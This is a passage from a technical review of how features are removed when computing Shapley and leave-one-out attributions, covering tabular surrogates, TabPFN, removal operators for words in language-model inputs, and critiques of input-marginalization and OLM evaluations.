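| Single neural surrogate | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| TabPFN, separate | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

Separate regressions tend to do best when they resemble the model being explained. The wine model is a random forest and the census model uses boosted trees, and for each, the regression of the same type as the model has the lowest error. The abalone model is smooth, and smooth regressions do better on it than forests. The regression methods had an advantage because the researchers tuned their settings but not those of the sampling methods.

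On the census data, the neural surrogate did worse than marginal removal, and a reimplementation of Frye and colleagues' surrogate did worse still, with an error of 0.085. In Frye and colleagues' census experiment, which explained a different model, their surrogate easily beat marginal removal. So we can't reliably judge how accurate a method will be in a particular case just from knowing which method it is.

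In simulations with normally distributed features, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate. The Gaussian method became relatively less accurate when the features were skewed. Marginal removal became relatively more accurate with only 100 training rows, because there was too little data to learn the dependence between features well.

### What it costs

Running f takes up most of the time in the sampling route. In one simulation, explaining 250 predictions with 8 features and 250 draws per subset required 15,875,000 model evaluations. The Gaussian method needed about 37 minutes of processor time for a slow model, but the same number of evaluations of a linear model takes about three seconds. Separate smooth regressions took under two minutes to train and then explained all 250 predictions in less than a second. The two neural surrogates took about 7.5 and 14 hours, almost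 all of it training.

Fitting a separate regression for each subset becomes impractical as the number of subsets grows. The census data require 16,382 regressions, which took 35 days of processor time with boosted trees and 98 days with random forests. The generative network took five and a half days and reached nearly the same accuracy.

### Pretrained tabular models

TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, makes separate regressions much faster. It takes a training table and new rows together as input and predicts the new rows' outcomes without further training. For each subset, the analyst supplies only the kept columns and f's outputs. On the abalone data with all eight features, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* reports an error 3.3% below the previous best, in about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours. On the census data,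 TabPFN took three days, or about 11 hours in a faster setting with nearly the same error. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier methods on ordinary processors, so these times overstate the gain from the method itself.

On the wine data, the versions of TabPFN had errors of 0.129 to 0.145, compared with 0.071 for random forests and 0.145 for marginal removal, which ignores dependence between features. The paper describes TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method when it isn't the best itself, which is fair for the census data but not for wine.

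TabPFN also did badly as a single surrogate when the researchers gave it complete training rows and marked features as missing only in the row to be explained. On the seven-feature abalone data, the error was above 5 in every version. The researchers suspect that TabPFN's pretraining included few tables with whole columns missing. Adding masked rows to the training table reduced the error to about 1.2, but the table could hold only 50,000 rows, which is about three rows per subset when there are 14 features.

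*ExplainerPFN* (2026) uses a pretrained tabular model to estimate feature importance without access to the model being explained. It can't test how the explained model responds to a changed input, so its scores depend even more on what the pretrained model has learned.

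## How can a word be removed from a text?

A table has a fixed set of columns, so an analyst who removes a value has to put another one in its place. In a text, the analyst can either replace a word or delete it, but either way changes something besides the missing word, such as the positions of the other words or the grammar of the sentence.

### Seven removal operators

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and also records the token's position. A removal operator is a specific way of removing text, and it can act on the text itself, on the embeddings or on the connections between positions.

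| Operator | Length and positions | Grammar | Familiar from training? | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | shorter, later words move up | may break, or may form a new sentence | short texts are | none |
| Zero or padding embedding | unchanged | leaves a gap | rarely | fixed |
| [UNK] token | unchanged | leaves a gap | in older models | fixed |
| [MASK] token | unchanged | leaves a gap | in masked language models | fixed |
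| Blocked attention | positions unchanged | leaves a gap | gaps inside a text rarely are | none |
| Random corpus word | unchanged for one-token words | usually breaks | the word is, the sentence rarely | marginal |
| Draw from a language model | unchanged for one-token words | usually intact | mostly | conditional |

**Deletion** works with any model, since every model can accept a shorter text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) warns that the remaining text may no longer be well-formed. For example, deleting "good" from "The film was not good" leaves "The film was not", which sounds unfinished. Deleting "not" leaves "The film was good", a normal review that makes the opposite claim. The model's output is then for a different review rather than for the original with one word unknown.

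**Fixed placeholders** keep the other words in position. One option is an embedding of zeros, which normally corresponds to no word. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) produces it by multiplying the word's embedding by zero. Multiplying by 0.25 instead removes the word partially, because it weakens the embedding without erasing it. Another option is a padding token, which brings short texts up to a common length. Padding tokens are almost as unusual an input as zeros, because developers normally set the model to ignore them.

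The [UNK] token stands for a word outside the model's vocabulary. Older models used it often, but most newer ones split rare words into known pieces and rarely use it. (The "UNKWORDS" placeholder in Sridhar and colleagues' experiments is ordinary text, not a special token.) [MASK] appears in the original training of BERT and RoBERTa, but usually not in their later training on a classification task.

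**Blocking attention** removes a word without a placeholder. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, tokens influence one another only through attention. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of information from other positions. If three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the analyst blocks the first, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that blocking a token in every layer gives the same result as deleting it and leaving the other tokens' position numbers unchanged, provided each position still has another token to attend to. This is because attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so the blocked token cannot affect the output. With "not" blocked, "good" is still the fifth word and the fourth position is empty, whereas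 ordinary deletion makes "good" the fourth word. Blocking "not" only in the last layer would not fully remove its influence, because neighbouring positions would already contain information about it from earlier layers.

Another option is to weaken attention instead of blocking it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes AtMan as changing the attention values before the model converts them into weights. Liaw and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on how to implement partial removal.

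**Replacing a word with a random one from the corpus** is marginal removal applied to text. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) repeats the causal argument that the replacement should not depend on the remaining features. This method produces some strange rows in a table, but mostly nonsense in a text, such as "The film was of good". The analyst must also choose between taking all the missing words from one other text and drawing each word separately from a frequency list. Separate draws break the relationships among the missing words, as they do among the columns of a table.

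**Replacing the word with a sample from a language model** is conditional removal if the model samples words according to their probability given the kept words. The new sentence is usually fluent, but fluency alone does not improve the scores. The model can also return the original word, as in the example below.

### Three scores for one "not"

In this invented example, a sentiment classifier gives "The film was not good" a 0.10 probability of being positive. The analyst wants the leave-one-out score of "not". A language model proposes three replacements: "very" with probability 0.5, "so" with probability 0.3 and "not" with probability 0.2. The classifier's outputs for the three resulting sentences are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.10, so the average output is

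0.5 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.79

| Operator | What the classifier reads | Output | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The film was good | 0.95 | −0.85 |
| [MASK] token | The film was [MASK] good | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| Language model | three sentences, averaged | 0.79 | −0.69 |

All three scores are correct for their comparison. Deletion compares the review with one that praises the film. The language model compares it with a mixture of plausible reviews that contain the other four words, and a fifth of that mixture is the original review. The [MASK] score is harder to interpret, because an output of 0.60 could mean either that the classifier allows for the possibility that the hidden word is a negation or that the unfamiliar token pushes its outputs towards the middle.

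If the analyst discarded the draws that return "not", the average output would rise to 0.96 and the score would be −0.86, almost the same as for deletion. The score of −0.69 is 80% of that, because 80% of the draws change the word. In general, a conditional leave-one-out score equals the average effect of changing the word multiplied by the probability that a draw changes it. If the context made "not" 90% likely and the other two words kept their relative frequencies, the score would shrink to −0.09 with the same classifier. Discarding the original word avoids this shrinkage but violates Covert and colleagues' requirement that v(S) not depend on the missing value.

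### Subwords, words, sentences and fields

The analyst also has to decide how much text counts as one feature. Scoring single tokens is convenient, but it can split a word in misleading places. If a model reads "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", deleting "un" reverses the meaning, just as deleting "not" did. Replacing each piece of a word with its own [MASK] token reveals how many pieces the word had. With conditional removal, the remaining piece often makes the missing one easy to guess, so neither receives much credit.

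Removing a whole sentence is less likely to leave ungrammatical text than removing a word, although a later "he" or "this" may lose its reference. Removing sentences also suits questions about which source a response relied on. In a small retrieval test by Liaw and colleagues, one of the twelve chunks in the context contained the answer, and removing that chunk lowered the probability of the model's response more than removing any other.

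Scores for small units don't generally add up to the score of the larger unit they form. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "not half bad" and 0 if any of the three words is missing. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the analyst treats "half bad" as one feature, that feature and "not" each receive 1/2, even though the separate scores for "half" and "bad" add up to 2/3. The score therefore depends on how the analyst divides the text into units, and an analyst who wants a score for a sentence should remove the whole sentence.

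When a table row is written out as text, each column's entry is a natural unit to remove. *TabSHAP* explains a language model trained on rows such as "age:50 workclass:private". Removing only the "5" could leave "age:0", an invalid value that may trigger hallucinations unrelated to the importance of age. *TabSHAP* therefore omits the whole entry, without replacing it with an average. The shortened prompt is still readable, but the model was trained on rows that listed every column, so a prompt with only two or three columns is unlike its training data.

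*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces information about price changes in a prompt instead of omitting it. When a component such as energy is "passive", the prompt gives its average value rather than the value in the scenario. The average is a fixed baseline for the whole field. This method compares the effect of an unusual price with that of a normal one, whereas omission compares giving a price with giving none. It works for prices but not for fields such as occupation or country, which have no average value.

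### Removing part of a prompt

The usual placeholders fit generative models poorly, because most of these models are trained to predict the next token from the preceding ones, without a mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless turns "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand", using a token chosen for each model, and claims that this avoids out-of-distribution artefacts. That claim needs evidence for every model, since a token with an unfamiliar embedding can itself create such artefacts.

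Masked diffusion language models are an exception because they generate text by filling in masked positions over many steps, so mask tokens are part of their normal input. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes the prompt by masking every prompt position while keeping the tokens generated so far. A partial answer with a fully masked prompt may still be an unusual input for the model.

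*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces every context token being explained with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks where a text stops, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. This is a fixed baseline. Ordinary generative models are trained on this token, but probably not on long rows of it in the middle of a prompt.

DeltaTrace runs the model on the original prompt and on a fully masked version, then traces the difference between the two runs back through the layers to the individual tokens. The token scores add up to the total difference, so Liang and colleagues also add them up to score sentences and passages. A passage's score is its share of the effect of masking all the context at once, which can differ from the effect of removing that passage alone. If two passages state the same fact, removing only one may not change the answer, but masking both does,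 and DeltaTrace divides that change between them.

Analysts usually remove the content of a prompt but keep the template around it. Naudot and colleagues ask a model which disease a patient most likely has, and treat each symptom in the prompt as a feature. The question is not a feature, so it stays. When all the symptoms are missing, the model still receives a request for a diagnosis, and it might name a common disease or ask for more information. The paper's theoretical analysis uses an empty string instead, and the Shapley values add up to a different total if the model responds differently to the empty string than to the question alone. Scores computed with a fixed template measure what the symptoms add to the question, but not how the question's wording affects the answer.

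### Measuring the effect on a generated answer

A classifier's output is already a number, but a generative model's output is a text. One way to obtain a number is to keep the model's original response fixed and measure how probable it is under each version of the prompt. For a response with tokens y1, y2 and so on, Liang and colleagues calculate

F(prompt) = Σ ln p(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_t−1)

where the sum runs over the positions t in the response. Suppose a two-token response has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 under the full prompt, and 0.4 and 0.5 after a removal. Its total probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the removed text has a score of ln(0.4 / 0.2), or 0.69. A negative score would mean that the response became more probable without that text.

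In this formula, the model always reads the earlier tokens of the original response before it predicts the next one. These tokens can reveal what the analyst removed. If a response begins by repeating that the patient has a fever, deleting "fever" from the prompt may reduce the probability of that repetition but hardly change the probability of the diagnosis that follows. The score then understates how much the diagnosis depended on the prompt. This matters especially for models that write long reasoning before they answer.

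The alternative is to generate a new response for each version of the prompt and compare it with the original one. Naudot and colleagues do this with an embedding model, which converts each response into a list of numbers, and use the cosine similarity of the two lists as v(S). This requires no access to the model's probabilities, and the later parts of a response can change along with the earlier ones. But the score also depends on the embedding model. "The patient probably has influenza" and "The patient probably does not have influenza" share most of their words, so their cosine similarity may be high even though they contradict each other.

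Similarity also ignores direction. If a symptom is evidence against the model's diagnosis, removing it would make the model more certain, but the response could stay the same, and the symptom would then appear irrelevant. *TabSHAP* compares the probabilities of all classes with and without certain fields, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. This captures changes in confidence, but a shift towards "high income" and an equal shift away from it can still count the same.

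*TabSHAP* also rescales its scores by subtracting the lowest one from all of them and dividing by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 become 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The lowest-scoring field always gets a final score of zero, even though it may still affect the output. The rescaled scores also no longer add up to the change in output.

Sampled responses vary even when the prompt stays the same, so Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, keep the response fixed and compare the model's next-token probabilities under two prompts. In their main experiment, one prompt includes a suggestion that the author of a story is in the wrong and the other doesn't. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of a distilled DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a keyword-assisted search found explicit mentions of it in only 113 of 500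 responses. Reading the responses for such mentions would often have missed the suggestion's influence. Im and colleagues compare the probabilities on both a response written with the suggestion and one written without it, so that their results don't depend on only one of the two texts.

### What sampling does to the Shapley axioms

If a generative model produces a new answer each time it runs, v(S) is not a single number. Naudot and colleagues examined which properties of the Shapley value still hold in this case. In the table, "null player" means that a feature with no effect scores zero.

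| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer for every use | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

Efficiency fails because the Shapley formula uses the same subset several times, and the model can answer differently each time. With two symptoms, fever and cough, the value for fever alone enters the score of fever with a weight of +1/2 and the score of cough with a weight of −1/2. These terms should cancel when the analyst adds the scores. If the model's two answers to the prompt with only fever have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the answer to the full prompt, the terms leave a remainder of 0.1.

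The "yes" entries for symmetry and null player are weaker guarantees than they seem, because Naudot and colleagues define both properties in terms of measured effects. Symmetry requires two symptoms to receive equal scores only if their measured effects are equal for every subset. When answers are sampled, the measured effects of two equally informative symptoms will rarely match, so their scores can differ. Similarly, a symptom that the model ignores can receive a positive or negative score by chance.

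Storing one answer per subset restores efficiency but does not make the scores accurate. If the stored answer for fever alone is unusual, it affects every score that uses this subset, even though the scores still add up. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that stored answers may make the model seem less random than it is. Averaging several answers reduces the noise but does not restore efficiency by itself, so an analyst can average several answers for each subset and store the average.

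The sliding window is a shortcut for long inputs. It calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time, keeps all the features outside the window, and averages each feature's results over the windows that contain it. Naudot and colleagues correctly conclude that symmetry fails, but their example does not follow this procedure because it leaves out the features outside the window. If a model outputs 1 when the first, third and fourth of four features are present, and 0 otherwise, those three features are interchangeable and have Shapley values of 1/3 each. A window of two features gives them 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 2.25 instead of 1.

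With ten features, calculating Shapley values takes 10,240 model runs if the model is rerun each time a subset is used, and 1,024 if its answers are stored and reused. A sliding window of three features takes about 64 runs. Naudot and colleagues compared the methods on prompts with four to ten symptoms, using GPT-4.1 mini with little randomness in its answers. The scores from stored answers agreed most consistently with those from new answers, while leave-one-out scores fluctuated. The scores from new answers, which served as the standard, were themselves noisy and came from one model, so the comparison measures how well the shortcuts approximate that calculation, not whether the scores describe the model's reasoning.

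### Letting the model guess its own missing token

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, remove a token without any placeholder or second model. They define the score of a prompt token as

score = ln[ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ]

An unknown token keeps its position but could be any token in the vocabulary. The second probability is therefore an average over all possible tokens, weighted by how likely each one is given the rest of the prompt. The paper calls the token "marginalized away", but in the debate over tabular data this would be called conditional removal, because the weights depend on the remaining tokens.

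An ordinary generative model predicts only from left to right, so it doesn't directly give the probability of a token based on the words on both sides of a gap. Shilpika and colleagues compute the weights with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each candidate after the preceding words by the probability of the following words given that candidate, then rescale the products so they add up to 1. The table applies this to the gap in "The film was … good", with three candidates and invented numbers.

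| Candidate | Probability after "The film was" | Probability that "good" follows | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0200 | 79.7% |
| not | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 19.9% |
| shot | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.4% |

"Shot" is the most likely continuation of "The film was", but it becomes very unlikely once "good" has to follow. Suppose the model responds "negative" to the original prompt with probability 0.9, and that this probability is 0.05 with "very" in place of "not" and 0.3 with "shot". The weighted average of the last two is about 0.22, so "not" receives a score of ln(0.9 / 0.22), or 1.41.

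The definition limits how high a score can be. The original token is one of the candidates, so the average is at least that token's weight times the probability of the response under the full prompt, and the score can't exceed ln(1/weight). For "not", with a weight of about 0.2, the limit is 1.61. A token with a weight of 0.99 can't score above about 0.01, even if replacing it would change the response greatly. Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero usually had few plausible replacements, and this limit explains part of that pattern.

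They interpret a token with a score near zero and many plausible replacements as a sign that the model's training has not converged, and they found more such tokens in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Comparing models this way may be informative, but a single such token is weak evidence that training has not converged. For example, the name of a character in an arithmetic problem is hard to guess and irrelevant to the answer, even for a well-trained model.

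Their prompts also show how tokenization affects the scores. In one prompt, "Question" was a single token and received a high score, while the models split "Passage" into two tokens and gave it a lower one. For a small Llama model, the second token, "age", had a negative score, and the model ranked "entence" higher in that position. Replacing "age" with "entence" produced the non-word "Passentence", so a conditional draw of one token need not produce a real word. The model's answer still became more coherent, and it matched the answer given with "Sentence".

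The same model supplies both the response and the weights, so no second model can introduce errors. But if the model poorly estimates which words belong in a prompt, the weights will still be poor. This could affect models trained to answer questions, since developers often train them to predict the answers and not the users' words.

The method also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, scoring a 40-token prompt requires four million versions of it. Shilpika and colleagues tested models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven short prompts, and suggest using only the most probable candidate tokens in future. They remove one token at a time. Removing two together, as a Shapley calculation would require, means averaging over ten billion pairs of candidates unless the analyst ignores most of them.

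## Does replacing a word with plausible alternatives give better scores?

Two papers from 2020 removed words from text classifiers' inputs by averaging over likely replacements predicted by BERT, a masked language model. Both argued that deletion and fixed placeholders create unnatural sentences, which produce misleading scores. A later re-examination confirmed that the new sentences were more natural but found no evidence that the scores were better when only one word was missing at a time.

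### Two methods from 2020

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier assigns this sentence a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, so the comma looks like evidence of a positive review.

Their method, input marginalization, hides the word and asks BERT for the probability of every token in its vocabulary at that position. It then puts each candidate into the gap, runs the classifier, and averages the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities. If w is a candidate and f is the classifier's output, the score is

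score = L(f(x)) − L( Σ p(w | other words) · f(x with w in the gap) )

where L(q) = log₂[q / (1 − q)] converts a probability to log odds. In the example, putting "not" in place of the comma lowers the output to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002. If all other candidates left the output almost unchanged, the comma would score about 0.07, compared with 2.5 for the padding token.

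BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so Kim and colleagues use only candidates with a probability above 0.00001. This leaves an average of 791 candidates per word, and the resulting scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary.

They report three gains over the padding token on film reviews from the SST-2 data set:

- When they replaced the highest-scoring words with words drawn from BERT, the classifier's output fell faster. The area under the output curve was 0.4972 for input marginalization and 0.5284 for padding, where lower is better. An unknown-word token scored 0.5170.
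- The ten highest-scoring words included 72% of the words that human annotators had tagged with the matching sentiment, compared with 64% for padding.
- Words tagged as neutral had an average score of 0.053 instead of 0.175.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, use the same average in a method called OLM, but subtract probabilities instead of log odds:

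score = f(x) − Σ p(w | other words) · f(x with w in the gap)

They estimate the sum by drawing 100 replacements for each word from BERT. Their example is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Of the seven methods they compared, only OLM and its variant OLM-S gave "forced" a high score. Some likely replacements, such as "warm" and "beautiful", made the classifier almost certain that the review was positive. OLM-S reports the standard deviation of the outputs across the replacements, so it measures how sensitive the classifier is to that position, regardless of which word is there.

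The average correlation between OLM's scores and deletion scores was 0.60 on a sentence-inference task, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judgments of grammar. Harbecke and Alt take this as evidence that OLM gives distinctive explanations. They also argue that OLM allows a more faithful analysis and improves on existing methods because it has a firmer theoretical foundation. Their experiments compare the methods' scores with one another but don't measure which are more faithful, and Harbecke and Alt note that no general test of explanations exists.

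### The limit on a predictable word's score

Both methods combine conditional removal with leave-one-out, so, as in the earlier example of "not", a score shrinks when the language model is likely to return the original word. Let p be BERT's probability for the original word, and m the average output over all the other candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The average over all candidates is then p·f(x) + (1 − p)·m, and OLM's score is

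f(x) − p·f(x) − (1 − p)·m = (1 − p) · [f(x) − m]

The factor 1 − p depends only on BERT. Since f(x) and m are both probabilities, they can differ by at most 1, so the score's absolute value is at most 1 − p.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of how restrictive this is. One review calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. A text from an inference task describes people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". The table lists BERT's probability for some of the original words and the limit that follows from each probability.

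| Word | BERT's probability | Largest possible size of OLM's score |
|---|---|---|
| stepping | 0.9793 | 0.0207 |
| stone | 0.9760 | 0.0240 |
| hot | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| air | 0.9877 | 0.0123 |
| balloons | 0.9628 | 0.0372 |

Even if a classifier based its whole decision on "stepping", OLM's score for the word would not exceed 0.0207. With 100 draws, about 98 would return "stepping" itself, so the score would depend on the remaining two or so.

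Such words are common. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of tokens in film reviews, 59% in the inference task and 65% in a reading-comprehension task with longer texts. When the guess was right, BERT gave it an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86.

They apply the same argument to input marginalization and conclude that it always gives predictable words near-zero scores. This is not quite right, because log odds can magnify a small change in probability. If every alternative to "stepping" drove the output to 0, the score would depend on the classifier's original confidence as follows:

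| Original output f(x) | Highest possible log-odds score for "stepping" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.64 |
| 0.9996 | 5.75 |

The last output is the classifier's confidence for one of the reviews in *Double Trouble*. So input marginalization can give a predictable word a high score if the classifier is very confident and the alternatives would change its prediction. The strict limit applies only to OLM, although input marginalization has a similar limit when the classifier is less confident.

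Predictability also affects one of the improvements that Kim and colleagues report. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider the new scores more reasonable. But the classifier hadn't changed. A likely reason for the lower scores is that BERT had learned to expect these words in film reviews.

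### Tests that favour their own method

Pham and colleagues compared input marginalization with simpler methods on three data sets, using six tests. The classifiers they explained were versions of BERT trained for each task. They averaged over only BERT's ten most likely words instead of a longer list of candidates. The scores from the two lists had an average correlation of 0.72, but the overall test results were similar.

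Their first test, Deletion, removes the highest-scoring words one at a time until 20% of the text is gone. It records the classifier's output after each step and calculates the area under the curve of those outputs. If the scores identify the words that matter, the output falls quickly and the area is small. The second test replaces each word with BERT's most likely suggestion instead of deleting it. Kim and colleagues had used essentially this second test but not compared their method with plain deletion.

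| Data and test (lower is better) | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Deletion | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| Film reviews, BERT variant | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| Inference (e-SNLI), Deletion | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| Inference (e-SNLI), BERT variant | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |

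Plain deletion ranks first in both Deletion tests, and input marginalization ranks last. Input marginalization ranks first in both BERT variants of those tests. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern on film reviews when they used RoBERTa instead of BERT to suggest words.

They conclude that each test favours the method that removes words in the same way. In the first step of the Deletion test, no ranking can do better than leave-one-out scores computed by deletion, because the word with the highest score is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the output most. The BERT variant has a different bias. If a method ranks "hot" first in the text about balloons, BERT puts "hot" back and the output doesn't fall. A method that gives low scores to predictable words avoids this penalty, even when the classifier relies on those words.

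This removes the main support for the gain that Kim and colleagues reported, but it doesn't show that plain deletion is better. Plain deletion's better results in the Deletion test are just as circular, because that test also deletes words.

### Retraining, human labels and random weights

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) is a test designed to avoid penalising a classifier for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers delete the highest-scoring words from every training and test example, train a new classifier on the shortened texts, and measure its accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the more useful the deleted words were. Pham and colleagues trained five classifiers for each setting on the film reviews. Without deletions, the average accuracy was 92.62%.

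| Words chosen by | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion scores | 74.59% | 68.94% | 67.89% |
| Input marginalization | 76.22% | 70.07% | 66.54% |
| Random choice | 89.22% | 87.75% | 85.62% |

Both methods find words that matter far more than random ones. At 10%, plain deletion is better by 1.63 points (p = 0.037). The differences at 20% and 30% are not statistically significant, nor are those in three more comparisons where BERT replaced the words. One significant result in six is weak evidence for plain deletion, because six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about a quarter of the time. It is safer to conclude that the two methods perform about equally well.

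This is still a disappointing result for input marginalization. A retrained classifier can learn to infer a missing word from its context, so deleting a predictable word should reduce its accuracy only slightly. ROAR therefore measures something close to what conditional removal measures, and we might have expected input marginalization to score best. One possible reason it didn't is that ROAR deletes several words at once. "Stepping" is easy to guess next to "stone", but not when both are missing.

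Pham and colleagues also compared the highest-scoring words with words that people had marked as important. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the marked words and highlights few others. Deleting words scored slightly higher than replacing them on film reviews (0.534 against 0.519). For words that all three annotators had marked in the inference task, deletion scored 0.521 and replacement scored 0.457.

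The gap was largest in reading comprehension, at 0.232 against 0.093. The annotators had marked whole sentences there, so every "the" in an important sentence counted as important. Input marginalization highlighted only 6% of the tokens, compared with 27% for plain deletion and 16% for the annotators. The gap may reflect how many words each method highlights more than whether it finds the right ones. Human labels also show what people regard as evidence, which may differ from what a classifier uses.

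In the last test, Pham and colleagues randomised the weights in the classifier's final layer, which should change any scores that describe the classifier. On film reviews, 71% of the plain deletion scores changed sign and the average change in size was 0.46, compared with 62% and 0.31 for input marginalization. The inference task showed the same pattern. The input marginalization scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three randomisations.

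The formula predicts this, because BERT's probabilities stay the same when the classifier changes. As with any conditional score, part of the result comes from the second model, here BERT.

### One missing word or many

Pham and colleagues suggest that realistic replacements help little because deleting a single word does little harm. Deleting a word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on inference and 1.1 on reading comprehension. Replacing the word with BERT's suggestions lowered accuracy by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points respectively.

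Accuracy is a coarse measure here because it changes only when the predicted class does. Deleting any word in a review could lower a classifier's confidence from 0.99 to 0.80 without affecting accuracy, but that drop would still enter every word's importance score. Harbecke and Alt describe how, if a classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative, deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" lowers the output, so words with no sentiment of their own look positive.

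LIME is a better candidate for realistic replacements because its variants lack about half the words on average. Deleting that many words lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Pham and colleagues therefore had BERT fill all the gaps in LIME's variants, using only its most likely suggestion for each. In the ROAR test with deleted words, accuracy fell further than with ordinary LIME, which means that the new scores picked out more useful words:

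| Words chosen by | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME | 75.51% | 75.30% | 77.45% |
| LIME with BERT replacements | 73.99% | 72.22% | 70.82% |

The improvement also appeared when BERT replaced the deleted words in the ROAR test, though at 30% it was only 0.09 points. Agreement with human labels fell slightly, from an F1 score of 0.568 to 0.557.

These results support realistic replacements when many words are missing, but they don't make LIME the best choice. Plain leave-one-out deletion reached 68.94% and 67.89% at the two higher rates, lower than LIME with BERT. LIME with BERT also differs from conditional removal because it fills each gap with a single suggestion instead of averaging over all plausible words. If BERT gives "good" a probability of 0.4 and "bad" 0.35, LIME always uses "good".

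### Do the results carry over to larger models?

Pham and colleagues explained classifiers trained for one task, with at most a few hundred million parameters. Instruction-tuned models, which carry out a task described in the prompt, may react differently to broken text. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters. They changed the highest-scoring words in film reviews and counted a changed review as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews.

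| Treatment of the highest-scoring words | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Words written by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The ranges cover the three attribution methods used to choose the words. Erasing words hardly made the text unusual for the fine-tuned version, which fits the finding that deletion does little harm to classifiers trained for one task. The case for realistic replacements looks much stronger for the instruction-tuned version, but the measure is designed to give fluent text better scores. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also changed at least 10% of the words and had the other model write replacements that would change the prediction, so their experiment doesn't test input marginalization.

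*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from a newer method, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the gaps in LIME's variants with fluent replacements. The paper measures how well the scores separate words that people marked as important from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing. The method scored 0.681 on film reviews, 34% above ordinary LIME, and 0.598 on ungrammatical sentences, 135% above it.

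The percentages make the gains look more impressive than they are because ordinary LIME had low scores to begin with. They imply scores of about 0.51 on film reviews, which is no better than chance, and about 0.25 on ungrammatical sentences, where reversing LIME's ranking would have given 0.75. The test used only 150 texts, and the classifiers were again small BERT models, with the large model used only to write the replacements.

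We also can't conclude much about conditional removal from this result. Claude wrote half of the variants to keep the original label and half to push the classifier towards another one, and the method was more likely to mask words that already seemed important, such as strong sentiment words. The scores could therefore be influenced by which words Claude treats as carrying sentiment, which would raise their agreement with human labels even if the classifier relied on other words.

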